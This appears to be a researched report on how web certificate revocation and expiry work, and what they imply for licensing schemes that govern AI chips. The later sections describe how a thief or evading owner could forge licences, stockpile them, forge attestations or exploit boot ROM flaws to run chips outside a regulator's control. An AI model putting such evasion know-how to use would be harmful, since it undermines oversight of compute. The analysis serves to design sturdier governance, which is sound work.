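PC firmware ignores a certificate's expiry date, but web browsers enforce it and warn users away from sites whose certificates have expired. Browsers have been much less reliable at detecting revoked certificates. In 2025, certificate issuers and the main browser makers voted to cut the longest permitted lifetime from 398 days to 47 by 2029. A stolen website key should then stop working within weeks, even if nobody revokes its certificate.

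### How a website proves its identity

A website certificate is a statement, signed by a certificate authority (CA), that a particular public key belongs to a particular domain name. Before signing, the CA checks that the applicant controls the domain. The website's server keeps the matching private key and uses it to prove its identity when a browser connects.

Another key certifies the CA's signing key, and the chain ends at a root certificate already stored in the browser or operating system. No higher key certifies a root, just as none certifies a key fused into a chip, but the root is stored in software that an update can change. *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) counted 222 roots in one version of Apple's desktop operating system.

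Someone who copies a server's private key can impersonate the site until the certificate expires. The site's administrator should install a new certificate with a new key and ask the certificate authority (CA) to revoke the old one. Revocation doesn't alter the old certificate, so the thief can still present it. The CA can only announce that the certificate is no longer good, and every browser has to learn of the announcement.

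### Published lists and live queries

The older way to announce a revocation is a certificate revocation list, a file of serial numbers that the CA signs and republishes regularly. The browser downloads the list, checks the signature and looks for the certificate's number. APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) shows a list from Let's Encrypt, now the largest CA. The list had 1,562 entries and was valid for nine days, so a browser that kept its copy that long could miss any revocation made in the meantime.

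Revocation lists can also be large. In the 2015 study, half of them were under 900 bytes, but most certificates were covered by the longer ones. The median certificate's list was 51 kilobytes, and the largest list was 76 megabytes. A browser would have to download the list before it could safely show the page, and browser makers were unwilling to make users wait.

With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), which NVIDIA uses for its GPUs' identity certificates, a client asks about one certificate instead of downloading a list of revoked ones. The answer is usually under a kilobyte, but a browser still has to wait for it, and a page that loads material from dozens of domains may need dozens of answers. The CA also learns which site someone is visiting and from which IP address. Because queries usually travel unencrypted, anyone watching the connection can learn this too.

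Browser makers also had to decide what to do when a revocation check gets no answer. According to a comment on denschub's *Sites serving revoked TLS certificates*, an entry in Mozilla's bug tracker, about 10% of live queries fail because of network errors. Refusing to connect each time would block many honest sites, so most browsers treated the certificate as good. That made the check nearly worthless against a deliberate attack, because an attacker who can impersonate a site usually controls part of the victim's connection and can block the query too.

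A variant called stapling has the website's server fetch the CA's signed answer and send it with the certificate. This removes the extra delay and the privacy leak, but few administrators turned it on. In 2015, only about 3% of certificates were used solely on servers that supported it. A thief's server can also leave the answer out, and a browser that tolerates a missing answer will connect anyway.

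### What administrators did after Heartbleed

Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption software used by many web servers, became public on 7 April 2014. It let anyone on the internet read parts of a server's memory, possibly including its private key, without leaving a trace. Every affected site needed to repair its software, install a certificate with a new key and revoke the old certificate at about the same time.

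Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues used Heartbleed as a natural experiment in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*. They scanned the whole internet roughly weekly from October 2013 to April 2014 and kept the 628,692 valid certificates belonging to the million most popular domains. They worked out which servers had run the flawed software and checked the CAs' lists for revocations.

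Researchers found 107,712 certificates whose keys an attacker could have taken through the Heartbleed bug. By 30 April 2014, administrators had replaced about 27% of them and revoked fewer than 13%. Administrators didn't revoke the old certificate in 60% of the replacements they made because of Heartbleed, so a thief could have gone on using it. About 4% of these replacements reused the old key, so a thief who had that key could have used it with the new certificate too.

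The researchers concluded that the delay came from people, either administrators who didn't request revocation or CA staff who didn't act. Revocations dropped every weekend, and the CAs' publishing schedules weren't the cause, because 95% of the revocation lists were less than a day old. *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) points out that site owners whose hosting company manages their certificates generally have no direct way to revoke them.

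The study measured only exposure, and nobody knows how many of those keys attackers took. But some of the unrevoked certificates were valid into 2020, and the researchers recommended shorter lifetimes.

### Which browsers noticed?

Liu and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, then tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system. Their 244 test cases varied which certificates were revoked and which parts of the checking system were out of order. No mobile browser checked for revocation. Every browser except Internet Explorer accepted a website's own certificate when its revocation status was unavailable.

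Administrators reportedly said there was no point in revoking certificates because browsers rarely checked whether they had been revoked, while browser makers gave the rarity of revocations as their reason for not checking.

Chrome had stopped making live queries in 2012 and relied instead on a short list of revocations that Google selected and sent to every copy of the browser. In 2015 that list covered 0.35% of known revocations. A decade later it covered about 1%, or 35,000 out of four million, according to *CRLite*, Mozilla's account of a competing system in Firefox. In *Revoked Test Certs Show "Valid"*, a thread on Let's Encrypt's forum, a user opened a test page with a deliberately revoked certificate in Edge, Brave and Safari, and none showed an error. Three browsers on a couple of devices are weak evidence, but the result fits Mozilla's figure.

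### The 24-hour rule and DigiCert

CAs and browser makers set common rules through the CA/Browser Forum. These rules have always required a CA to revoke a certificate within 24 hours in certain cases, including stolen keys and some errors by the CA.

On 29 July 2024 DigiCert, one of the largest CAs, told customers that it would revoke about 83,000 certificates within a day. In one of its methods for checking control of a domain, DigiCert had sometimes left out an underscore that the rules required, though no key had leaked. About 6,800 customers had to replace certificates, some on systems they could not safely change overnight. Alegeus, which provides software for health-benefit accounts, sued, and a federal court in Utah issued a temporary restraining order that stopped DigiCert from revoking Alegeus's certificates. DigiCert also gave other customers who couldn't meet the deadline until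 3 August.

The delay probably did little harm, because the missing underscore would have been very hard to exploit. But a CA that revokes on time faces anger and legal costs from customers whose services stop, while the risk from waiting falls mostly on people who aren't its customers. A chip maker that planned to cancel a key on customers' machines at a day's notice could expect similar lawsuits.

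The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), which proposed shorter certificate lifetimes, acknowledges that revocation doesn't consistently happen even when everyone knows which certificates a CA must revoke and by when. It contrasts this with expiry, which browsers enforce very reliably.

### From 398 days to 47

An Apple employee proposed the ballot, with support from Google, Mozilla and the CA Sectigo. When voting closed on 11 April 2025, twenty-five CAs had voted in favour, none against, and five had abstained. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla also voted in favour.

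The University of Texas' *(DC) Certificate Lifespans Shrinking* lists the dates for each step. The table's last column assumes that a thief takes the key at a random moment in the certificate's life and that nobody revokes the certificate, which leaves half its lifetime on average.

| Period | Longest lifetime | Average time left after a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days |
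| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 23.5 days |
| Let's Encrypt's optional short-lived certificates | 160 hours | 80 hours |

The 200-day limit was therefore in force in October 2026. According to Stanford University's guidance to its staff, it applies only to new certificates, so the last 398-day certificates can run until April 2027. In July 2026, CA/Browser Forum (2026) still treated the schedule as current when it proposed aligning its rules for another class of certificate with that schedule.

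The vote also cuts how long a CA can rely on an earlier check that the applicant controls the domain, from 398 days to 10 by 2029. A thief who has a server's key but doesn't control the domain can't pass a new check.

Shorter certificate lifetimes help only if the administrator makes a new key at each renewal. A server sends its certificate to every visitor, so if the new certificate contains the old public key, someone who stole the matching private key can download the certificate and keep impersonating the server. In the Heartbleed researchers' data, up to 53% of ordinary replacements kept the same key.

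### The end of live queries

Let's Encrypt switched off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025 and now publishes only certificate revocation lists. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives privacy as the main reason, because a government could legally compel a CA to record who visited which site. The service was also expensive to run, handling about 340 billion queries a month at its peak that year.

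ISRG, the non-profit behind Let's Encrypt, reassured people who used its certificates outside browsers that most software carries on when a live revocation query gets no answer. That made it safe to turn the queries off, though it was also why they had given such weak protection.

On 15 January 2026 Let's Encrypt made its 160-hour certificates available to everyone. *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (McPherrin, 2026) calls revocation "an unreliable system" and presents the short lifetime as a way to depend on it less. According to DigiCert, a 2023 rule means that certificates that expire within seven days need no revocation information.

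Few sites use such short lifetimes yet. Let's Encrypt has no plan to make them the default, and in July 2026 the vast majority of its certificates still lasted 90 days, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*. By February 2028, it intends to issue only certificates that last 45 days or less.

Short lifetimes make websites more dependent on the CA. In May 2026 Let's Encrypt temporarily stopped issuing certificates. Existing sites kept working but could not renew their certificates, according to mySites.guru (2026). Many sites renew a 90-day certificate after 60 days, which leaves them a month to spare. A site that renewed a 160-hour certificate halfway through its lifetime would have just over three days.

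### A complete list in every browser

Mozilla tried to fix revocation with CRLite, which sends every copy of desktop Firefox a compressed record of all known revocations. The browser checks this record on the user's machine instead of querying the CA when the user opens a page, so the CA doesn't learn which sites the user visits and an attacker has no response to block.

The compression relies on public logs of the certificates CAs issue. Suppose the logs hold a billion current certificates and CAs have revoked four million of them. A compact table called a filter can recognise all four million, but it will also wrongly flag some good certificates, say one in 256, or about 3.9 million. Because the logs list the good certificates too, Mozilla can work out in advance which ones the filter will wrongly flag. A second filter only has to separate the four million revoked certificates from those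 3.9 million good ones, which takes far less space than listing serial numbers.

Mozilla reports that the CRLite record requires each user to download about 300 kilobytes a day, compared with 300 megabytes to download all the CAs' lists. Firefox updates the record every 12 hours. As the share of checks that used CRLite rose from zero to 80%, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds. Mozilla was measuring its own product, but the results counter the old objections about size and delay. The remaining weakness is that administrators still have to ask for revocation.

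Expiry also helps keep pushed revocation lists short, because a certificate's entry can come off the list once the certificate expires. Mozilla supported shorter certificate lifetimes partly for this reason.

Such a list would suit a chip's driver or operating system better than its boot ROM. Firefox's users benefit from an up-to-date list, but the owner of a governed chip might prefer an old one.

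### What expiry would need on a chip

A browser can enforce an expiry date because its computer usually gets the time from the internet and its user has no reason to set the clock wrong, but the owner of a chip with an expired licence has a reason to set the clock back. The chip would therefore need either a clock that the owner can't adjust and that keeps running when the chip has no power, or a signed message giving the time. That message would have to answer a fresh request from the chip, as in Petrie's alternative to the licence counter, and the chip would depend on another private key, which signs the time.

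Petrie's licences avoid clocks by counting cycles of use, so an unused licence does not expire as a dated one would. If the signing key leaked, an owner could stockpile forged licences and use them years later, unless the chip had stopped accepting that key.

Expiry dates work better for licences than for firmware, because a server still has to start after three years in a warehouse. If its firmware's signature had expired by then, it might have no way to fetch a replacement.

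The web's move to relying on expiry also came only after automatic renewal became common. Let's Encrypt says it chose a 90-day lifetime for its certificates in 2015 to encourage automation while leaving manual renewal possible. An isolated data centre with thousands of chips would need similar software to request and install licences.

### A stolen root doesn't expire in time

Expiry limits how long a thief can use one website's stolen key. It doesn't stop someone who steals a CA's key, because they can sign a new certificate for any domain whenever the last one expires. In a licensing scheme, the governance key corresponds to the CA's key and each licence to a website's certificate, so shorter licences would not stop a thief who has the governance key.

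Root certificates have expiry dates, usually many years away, but they carry no address where a browser could check for revocation. Liu and colleagues note that the only way to revoke a root is to remove it from the trusted list on each device. Browser makers do this with software updates, which they sign with their own keys.

This works because most users install browser updates automatically and the affected websites can buy certificates from another CA. A regulator could have its public key in a chip's firmware replaced in much the same way, but only if the chip's owner installs the update.

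## Could revocation be used, or misfire, to disable a fleet?

Revocation could disable a fleet. It is meant to be permanent, and a chip maker can't restore a burnt fuse, so if an instruction cancels one key too many, no later update can undo the damage. The instruction could come from a thief, from a rightful key holder who wants the chips to stop, or from an engineer who typed the wrong number. A browser maker that removes the wrong root certificate, by contrast, can put it back in the next release.

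### What could stop every chip at once

| Event | What the chip does next | What would bring it back |
|---|---|---|
| Someone burns the revocation bit of every usable key | Rejects all firmware at its next start | Nothing; the owner has to replace the chip |
| Someone raises the minimum version above every working release | Rejects those releases at its next start | A new release with a high enough version number, signed with a valid key |
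| The regulator withholds licences | Starts, but stops computing once its allowance runs out | A new licence |
| A certificate the chip needs expires | Starts, but fails whichever check uses the certificate | A new certificate, or software that doesn't need the old one |

The first two methods usually require someone to get signed firmware running on the chips. An owner who suspects that an update would disable the chip can refuse it, so they would work mainly against owners who install routine updates without suspicion. Withholding licences also works against a wary owner, because nothing has to reach the chip. Cancelling a licence that the chip already holds is harder, since the owner could block the message.

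AMD's *Versal ACAP System Software Developers Guide* (2020) says a Versal chip that has lost all three primary keys is "no longer bootable".

On some chips an attacker might not need a signing key. Malicious code that reached the writable key-state fuses on an OpenTitan chip could mark all four slots for each signature scheme as revoked. According to OpenTitan, early firmware must lock those fuses to prevent this kind of denial of service. If a firmware release left out that lock, ordinary malware might be able to brick the chip.

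The second event is less final. Caliptra's minimum security version number (SVN) can't be lowered after a mistaken increase, but CHIPS Alliance notes that a new release at or above that minimum will still run. Caliptra also doesn't let a release set a minimum above its own SVN, so the release that raised the minimum always passes the version check. The fleet stops only if that release is broken, for example if it crashes before it can accept another update. Engineers would then have to reload each machine by some other route.

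A thief with a signing key could cause this deliberately. The Update Framework, a design for secure software updates, calls the general method a fast-forward attack: the attacker pushes version numbers so high that genuine updates look out of date. If a thief signed Caliptra firmware with an SVN of 128, the highest the reference fuse layout can record, the manufacturer could still recover with a clean release at 128, but the counter would be full and could never again block a flawed release.

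Ordinary mistakes can also stop part of a chip from working. To save fuses, CHIPS Alliance allows several components to share one minimum-version counter. If a network controller's firmware is at version 5 and a memory controller's is at version 3, a release that raises their shared minimum to 5 will make the chip reject the memory controller's firmware. CHIPS Alliance recommends that release-building software check for this conflict.

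### What a thief could cancel on Jetson Thor

The following is an inference from NVIDIA's published rules, and NVIDIA describes no such attack. It assumes a module with the revocation-policy bit burned. On such a module, firmware can cancel a key only if the key is numbered below the one that signed the firmware and neither copy of the boot software still uses it.

Suppose a thief steals key 14 and installs a bootloader signed with it as both copies on every module in a fleet. That bootloader could cancel keys 0 to 13. The modules would still start, but they would reject the manufacturer's existing releases and run only firmware signed with key 14, which the thief holds, or key 15. The manufacturer could recover by signing a new bootloader with key 15 and cancelling key 14. That would leave the fleet with only key 15 of its original sixteen keys, and nobody can revoke it.

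A thief with key 15 could cancel all the other keys. The manufacturer could sign with key 15 too, so the modules would run whichever party's firmware someone installed last. If the manufacturer had lost its own copy of key 15, it could never sign firmware for those modules again.

NVIDIA's wording implies that the numbering rule doesn't apply when the policy bit is unburned, so someone who stole any one key might then be able to cancel most of the others. NVIDIA doesn't state in its public documents whether its data-centre GPUs follow either rule.

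### Fleets that have stopped

None of the cases below involved a burnt revocation fuse. Two were attacks on network equipment that are useful only as analogies. The other two involved an expired certificate and a raised minimum version.

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, tens of thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe dropped off Viasat's KA-SAT network. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the attacker got in through a badly configured remote-access device and reached the network used to manage the modems. From there, the attacker used legitimate management commands to overwrite essential data in the flash memory of many modems at once.

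A factory reset could fully restore the modems, and some recovered after over-the-air updates. But a replacement was quicker for many customers, and Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 by the end of March. The company found no tampering with its firmware and mentions no stolen signing key. The modems ran the commands because the commands came through a trusted channel. A chip that burned revocation fuses on command from a management network would face a similar risk. NXP's i.MX943 reduces this risk because its signed firmware lists which keys the command can cancel.

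The second attack did permanent damage. Over 72 hours in October 2023, malware disabled home and small-office routers belonging to one American internet provider, according to *The Pumpkin Eclipse* (2024) by Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the telecoms company Lumen. 49% of the provider's modems disappeared from internet scans, and the provider had to replace the hardware.

The number of routers is less certain. IT Brew's *Lumen reports rare tailor-made router compromise and the security you can control* (2024) gives the team's count as more than 600,000, but Black Lotus Labs' report, as revised on 7 June 2024, gives "hundreds of thousands". The revised report concludes that the attack mainly hit ActionTec routers, about 179,000 of which vanished from the scans. The provider may have taken other models offline itself to limit the damage.

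The researchers never recovered the destructive part of the malware. They think it corrupted the routers' firmware and don't mention signing keys, so the case shows only what happens when a device can't reload its software. A chip with no valid key would be in a similar position.

The Chromecast failure involved a key, though not one that controlled start-up. On 9 March 2025, second-generation Chromecasts, which play video from a phone on a television, and Chromecast Audio devices stopped working, although no key had been stolen or revoked. According to Bitdefender's *Chromecast chaos*, the cause appeared to be a ten-year intermediate certificate that nobody had renewed.

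Google (2025) said in forum posts that it found the cause by 11 March, began sending a fix on 13 March and considered the fault repaired on 17 March. It did not say how many devices were affected. The fix could reach the devices because they could still start and download updates.

Owners who had tried a factory reset had to wait longer, because a reset device couldn't complete its setup and so couldn't join the home network to fetch the fix. Google finished distributing a new version of its phone app for these owners on 20 March. Several users reported getting round the problem earlier by setting their phone's clock back to before the certificate expired.

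A licensed AI chip could fail in a similar way. If an operator's chips stopped because the regulator was late with new licences, the operator might try restarting them. In Petrie's 2024 design, a restart discards the rest of the current licence, so chips that still had some allowance would lose it.

### Phones that can't go back

Phone makers use the same kind of rising minimum as Caliptra, and a phone that falls below it may stop working. In January 2026, owners of some OnePlus phones reported that the phones were bricked after they tried to install older software or an unofficial version of Android. The affected models reportedly included the OnePlus 13 and 15. An earlier Android Authority report said the usual repair tools would not work because the block was in the hardware.

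OnePlus told the same outlet that it had "temporarily paused" downgrades for security reasons and would allow them again in its next routine update. It sent owners of bricked phones to customer support, according to Android Authority's *Here's why OnePlus bricked your phone when you tried downgrading it* (2026). Neither the company nor the article gave the number of phones affected. If OnePlus did burn fuses, it can't lower the minimum version, so allowing downgrades would presumably mean reissuing older software with a higher version number.

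When Google moved the Pixel 6 to Android 13, an update raised the minimum counter value required for the phone's bootloader, which blocked the existing Android 12 releases. Google's *Developer Support images for Pixel* offered developers Android 12 builds with the newer bootloader and the higher counter, which the phones would accept. So a manufacturer can bring back old software after raising a minimum, provided that it still has its signing key and is willing to rebuild the old release.

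Raising the minimum can also disable the backup on Pixel phones, which, like Jetson modules, keep two copies of their software. Once the Pixel 10's May 2026 update starts successfully, the minimum rises, but the spare copy still contains the old bootloader. If the owner then installs a faulty build in the main copy, the phone tries the spare, rejects it and can't start. 9to5Google's *Pixel 10's May 2026 update prevents you from installing older Android versions* (2026) quotes Google's warning about this and its advice to put the update in both copies. Google gave the same warning for the Pixel 6 and Pixel 8 in May 2025. This mostly affects developers, since other owners rarely install builds by hand.

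### Precautions and their cost in an emergency

Most precautions against a bad revocation slow down a good one, which matters when a thief already has the key.

Letting only ROM code burn the minimum-version fuses, as CHIPS Alliance does, stops malware from burning them. It doesn't protect against a stolen key or a typing error, because the ROM acts on any file that passes its checks. The restriction also means an operator responding to a theft has to fully restart the chips, interrupting their work, before the new limits take effect.

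Another precaution is to confirm that the replacement works before giving up the old version. The Android Open Source Project tells makers of phones with two copies of the software to raise the stored minimum version only to match a copy that has already started successfully. If a device should be able to return to an earlier version, it suggests a minimum that every bootable copy still meets. This keeps the spare usable, but the device has to check every copy at each start, which can take longer.

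Caliptra's ROM does the reverse for its main firmware, burning the new minimum SVN before the release that requires it has run. A manufacturer could avoid this by shipping the same firmware twice, first with the old SVN and then, once it has proved reliable, with the new one. Until the second release arrives, the chips still accept the flawed version. On Jetson Thor, the equivalent drawback is the wait for the second update.

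A manufacturer can also try a revocation on a few machines first. With 100,000 chips, for example, it could update 1,000, then 10,000, then the rest, watching for problems for three days after each of the first two batches. A mistake that shows up in the first batch would disable 1,000 chips instead of 100,000. But the last 89,000 chips would go on accepting the stolen key for those six days, and the thief may learn from the first batch that the key is being revoked.

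The trial is useful only if it includes a full restart. A Caliptra chip with a wrongly burnt revocation bit keeps running until it next reads its fuses, so the mistake could spread through a data centre unnoticed and appear everywhere after a power cut. The trial machines also have to resemble the rest of the fleet. Microsoft tried to exclude PCs that also ran Linux from its August 2024 boot update, but the update still stopped Linux from starting on some of them.

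Delay gives the rightful key holder time to notice an instruction it didn't send. The internet's Domain Name System, which translates names into network addresses, uses such a delay when it replaces its root key. Servers that check its signatures must see the new key published for 30 days before they trust it automatically, according to ICANN, which coordinates the system. ICANN published the latest key on 11 January 2025 and set 11 October 2026 as the date to start relying on it alone. More than 95% of the servers that report their status had adopted it before then. Verisign's *2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover Initial Observations* describes the long wait as ample time for the rest to catch up.

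A delay of twenty-one months is fine for a planned change but would be disastrous after a theft. Even a shorter delay would need a clock that the chip's owner can't adjust, just as an expiry date would. The chip could count restarts or hours of use instead, but then the delay would never end for a chip in storage.

Requiring several people to approve a revocation stops a single thief or disgruntled employee from disabling a fleet. The chip itself must check for all the signatures, because an approval rule that exists only in the manufacturer's office won't stop someone who has stolen the key. Caliptra makes this check when a chip has a fused owner hash. Requiring several approvers doesn't rule out mistakes, since they can all sign the same wrong number.

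They can also be hard to assemble. According to slides from NOG.fi, a Finnish group of network operators, preparation for the second change of the DNS root key began in 2020 but stalled because the representatives who attend the key ceremonies couldn't travel during the pandemic. Normal ceremonies resumed in 2022. The organisers generated a new key in 2023, then abandoned it because the hardware security modules were reaching the end of their life. The old key hadn't been stolen, so the delay did little harm. Regulators from rival governments might find it at least as hard to meet quickly, although remote signing would help if they trusted the equipment.

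The last precaution is to make the final key impossible to revoke. A chip will then always accept some firmware, so nobody can brick a fleet by revoking keys alone. However, a thief who steals that key can use it for as long as the chips exist. The precaution also doesn't help a chip whose licence has run out and whose regulator won't sign another.

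## What would a compromised governance key mean for a fleet of AI chips?

If a regulator's licence-signing key leaked, anyone with a copy could run governed chips without permission until those chips received firmware with a new key. But a flawed boot ROM, or a stolen root key that nobody can revoke, would leave chips outside the regulator's control for as long as they worked.

This kind of licensing is still a proposal, so the four cases below are inferences from Petrie's 2024 design and the key arrangements on existing chips.

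| What fails | What an attacker could permit | What an attacker could forbid | Likely first sign | Can software repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The licence key leaks | Unlimited use of any chip | Use of genuine licences, on chips that accept a forged one with a very high number | Licence records that don't match | Yes, if the owner installs new firmware |
| The firmware signing key leaks, with a spare slot left | Firmware with no licence check | All use, on chips that run the thief's firmware | A firmware hash the manufacturer doesn't recognise | Yes, if the owner installs the update that revokes the key |
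| The last root key leaks | The same, for the life of the chip | The same | A signature from a key the manufacturer has never used | No |
| The boot ROM is flawed | Any code, with no key needed | All use, on chips the attacker can reach | A researcher publishes the flaw | No, though later software may limit the damage |

### The licence key leaks

Someone who stole the key could write a licence for any chip whose identity number they knew, and owners can read that number from their own chips. Petrie's design rejects a licence with an unreasonably large allowance, but the thief could get around this by writing more licences.

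The thief could make a chip refuse the regulator's genuine licences by forging one with a very high number, since the chip would then reject the lower-numbered ones that followed. The regulator would still have its own copy of the key and could keep issuing licences, but the chip wouldn't accept them. If the chip counts licences in fuses, the forgery could use up the whole counter. The thief would have to get the forged licence onto someone else's chip, which would be easiest if chips collected licences automatically from a server. A chip could limit the harm by refusing any licence numbered more than a few above its last one.

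The chip couldn't detect forged licences, because their signatures would be valid. The regulator might notice if it compared its records with the chips' attestations, because a chip that reports using licence 40 when the regulator has issued only 30 must have used a forgery. But an owner with forged licences would be unlikely to send that report and would probably just stop applying for licences. The regulator would then have to find out whether the chips had been switched off, sold or freed from its control. It would get even less warning about smuggled chips, because it wouldn't expect applications for them.

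The manufacturer can replace the regulator's compromised key with firmware that contains a new key and raises the minimum version. But the new firmware would also reject genuine licences signed with the old key, including any that honest owners had stored, and the restart needed for the update would erase whatever was left of the current licence. The regulator would therefore need replacements ready before the update went out. If each of a million chips had three licences in store, the regulator would need to issue three million new files, and people would have to carry some of them into isolated data centres.

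### The firmware signing key leaks, but a spare slot remains

A thief with the firmware signing key could run chips without licences. The thief could also stop other people's chips from working, for instance by cancelling their spare keys, but only on machines where the thief had managed to install forged firmware.

The public learned of the MSI and NVIDIA thefts because the extortionists published the files, but someone who wanted to run smuggled chips secretly would have no reason to publish anything. An unfamiliar firmware hash in an attestation or on a seized machine might be the only clue to the theft.

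The manufacturer would sign clean firmware with a spare key and revoke the stolen one. The regulator's key would not have leaked, so existing licences would still work. A chip running the thief's firmware uses up no licences, so an owner who kept collecting weekly licences for a year would have 52 unused ones when the chip returned to genuine firmware. Petrie's remedy for such stockpiling is to have chips attest that they have used their earlier licences, but a compromised chip's attestation might be false. Changing the regulator's key in the same update would cancel the stockpile.

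### The last root key leaks

If a chip has no spare keys left and can't revoke its last one, the manufacturer can keep signing updates with the stolen key, and owners can still install genuine firmware. But owners can also install the thief's firmware, whatever minimum version the manufacturer sets. Licensing on those chips would then depend on the owner's consent.

Revoking the last key, on chips that allow it, would help little. The revocation has to reach the chip in an update, and owners who mean to evade licences are the least likely to install one. Since revoking the last key disables the chip, it would mostly hurt owners who obey the rules.

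If the manufacturer has kept the last key offline and never used it, no genuine release carries its signature. Any file signed with it would therefore prove the theft, whereas a forgery signed with a key in weekly use could pass for a routine release.

### The boot ROM is flawed

Giving each batch of chips its own keys would limit the damage from a leak but not from a boot ROM flaw, because every batch has the same ROM. Such a flaw can also span generations if the designer reuses code. The Apple flaw published in 2019 affected seven generations of phone chip, and the first of those phones had gone on sale nearly eight years earlier.

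How soon anyone noticed would depend on who found the flaw. Security researchers usually want to publish, and chip makers learned of the Intel and AMD flaws from partners or outside researchers. A government that wanted to run unlicensed chips would want to keep the flaw secret and might use it for years.

An attacker who wanted to stop someone else's chips would need a way to reach them, which could mean getting into the building.

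### Freeing one chip or every chip

Owners could also defeat licensing by physically tampering with their chips. Following the RAND researchers, Petrie says it is most important to guard against attacks that someone could apply cheaply to thousands of chips. He is less worried about delicate hardware work that an expert must repeat on each chip.

Suppose, using invented prices, that stealing a key costs $5 million and using it costs nothing per chip, while tampering costs $100,000 for equipment plus $1,000 of work on each chip.

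| Chips freed | Cost per chip with a stolen key | Cost per chip by tampering |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $50,000 | $2,000 |
| 4,900 | $1,020 | $1,020 |
| 50,000 | $100 | $1,002 |

At these prices, a smuggler with 100 chips would tamper with them, and a state with 50,000 would try to steal the key. The thief could also give another owner a copy of the key at almost no cost, whereas each new owner who tampers must pay for the work again.

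Physical tampering may also leave marks, so Petrie proposes unannounced inspections and packaging that shows when someone has opened it. But an inspector would find no physical damage on a chip running on forged licences.

A boot ROM flaw falls somewhere between the two. Attackers need to find it only once, but they may have to do work on every chip to use it.

### Fifty thousand chips

If a licence key leaks in a fleet of one million chips and owners install firmware that revokes the key on 95% of them, the other 50,000 will still accept forged licences.

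That is a small share of the world's computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* that more than 15 million H100 equivalents had been sold in recent years. If every chip in the example were an H100, the whole fleet would be less than 7% of that total and the unrepaired part about 0.3%.

Who holds the 50,000 unrepaired chips matters more than the percentage. A single owner with all of them could finish a training run that needs five million chip-days (a chip-day is one chip working for one day) in 100 days. If the chips were split evenly among 1,000 owners, each would have 50 and would need about 274 years to finish the same run.

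Single buyers order chips on that scale. The US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to licensing records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped by then, and NVIDIA said it had since halted shipments of its H200 to China, so these figures show the size of orders, not chips in use. A fleet could be 95% repaired and still have all its unrepaired chips in a single order smaller than Alibaba's.

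Some owners who don't update their chips are careless, and others have a reason to keep the old key. A regulator would therefore learn more from the largest single holding of unrepaired chips than from the overall update rate.

### How quickly would new chips outnumber the old ones?

Manufacturers could give new chips new keys or a corrected ROM, and the old chips would make up a shrinking share of the total. On 29 October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. If the total in use grows at the same rate and nobody retires a chip, the old chips' share after *t* years is 1 / 2.5<sup>*t*</sup>.

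| Years after the repair reaches new chips | Old chips' share of all computing power |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 3 | 6.4% |
| 4 | 2.6% |

The 2.5 figure measures sales, not the total in use. After several years of steady growth, the two rise at about the same rate because most of the total was sold recently. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* makes a similar point, that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the total even if chips lasted forever.

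The old fleet's share of the total depends heavily on the growth rate. In *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, Emberson reports an earlier Epoch estimate that capacity had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, the old fleet would be 9% of the total after two years. If growth slowed to 1.5 times a year, it would still be 44%.

Retirements should reduce the share further, since Epoch AI thinks a typical chip lasts three to six years. But an owner who can't legally buy replacements may keep old chips running longer than a cloud company would.

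The calculation assumes that the new chips don't share the old weakness. If a manufacturer reused its root keys in the next generation, a leak would affect both generations.

A shrinking share also doesn't make the old chips less capable. Two years later, the owner with 50,000 of them could still finish the same training run in 100 days. Dilution therefore helps if the danger comes from having more computing power than everyone else, but much less if it comes from being able to train a particular model at all.

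### Why attestation may stop being evidence

The 95% figure would probably come from attestations. In Petrie's scheme, the manufacturer keeps each chip's public key and can use it to check the chip's signed attestations. An attestation is good evidence only if a chip running the wrong firmware can't sign a false one.

A leaked licence key doesn't make a chip's reports less trustworthy, because the chip's own key and firmware are still sound. If a firmware signing key leaks, whether a checker can trust the report depends on which code writes it. Caliptra's ROM issues its certificate before any firmware runs, so the certificate should describe the thief's firmware accurately, and a checker would see a hash it didn't recognise. On a chip whose main firmware writes and signs the report, the thief's version could give the same answers as genuine firmware.

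A boot ROM flaw can defeat both arrangements. If the attacker can also copy the device identity key, an ordinary computer could sign reports as if it were that chip, even when the chip is somewhere else.

A clean report is less useful to a regulator when evaders can forge one. Suppose that owners who want to evade licensing hold 2% of the chips. If none of them can forge reports, a clean report rules out evasion. If all of them can, every chip sends a clean report, and the regulator learns nothing from it because the chance that any given chip is evading is still 2%. If only half of the evaders can forge reports, a chip that sends a clean report has about a 1% chance of evading.

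Reports the regulator received before the leak would still be good evidence of the situation at the time, but the date of the leak may be unknown. For the period after the leak, the regulator would have to rely on evidence the chips don't produce, such as inspections, sales records and electricity use.

### Staged use and NVIDIA's objection

Researchers who favour licensing don't claim that the first version would withstand every attacker. Petrie proposes starting with a firmware update within about a year, then moving to sturdier hardware in new chips. He takes his estimate of two to four years for that hardware from the CNAS paper. Both versions could use the same licence files and approval process. He accepts that owners could physically attack chips running the first version, but expects this to be expensive or unreliable across thousands of chips.

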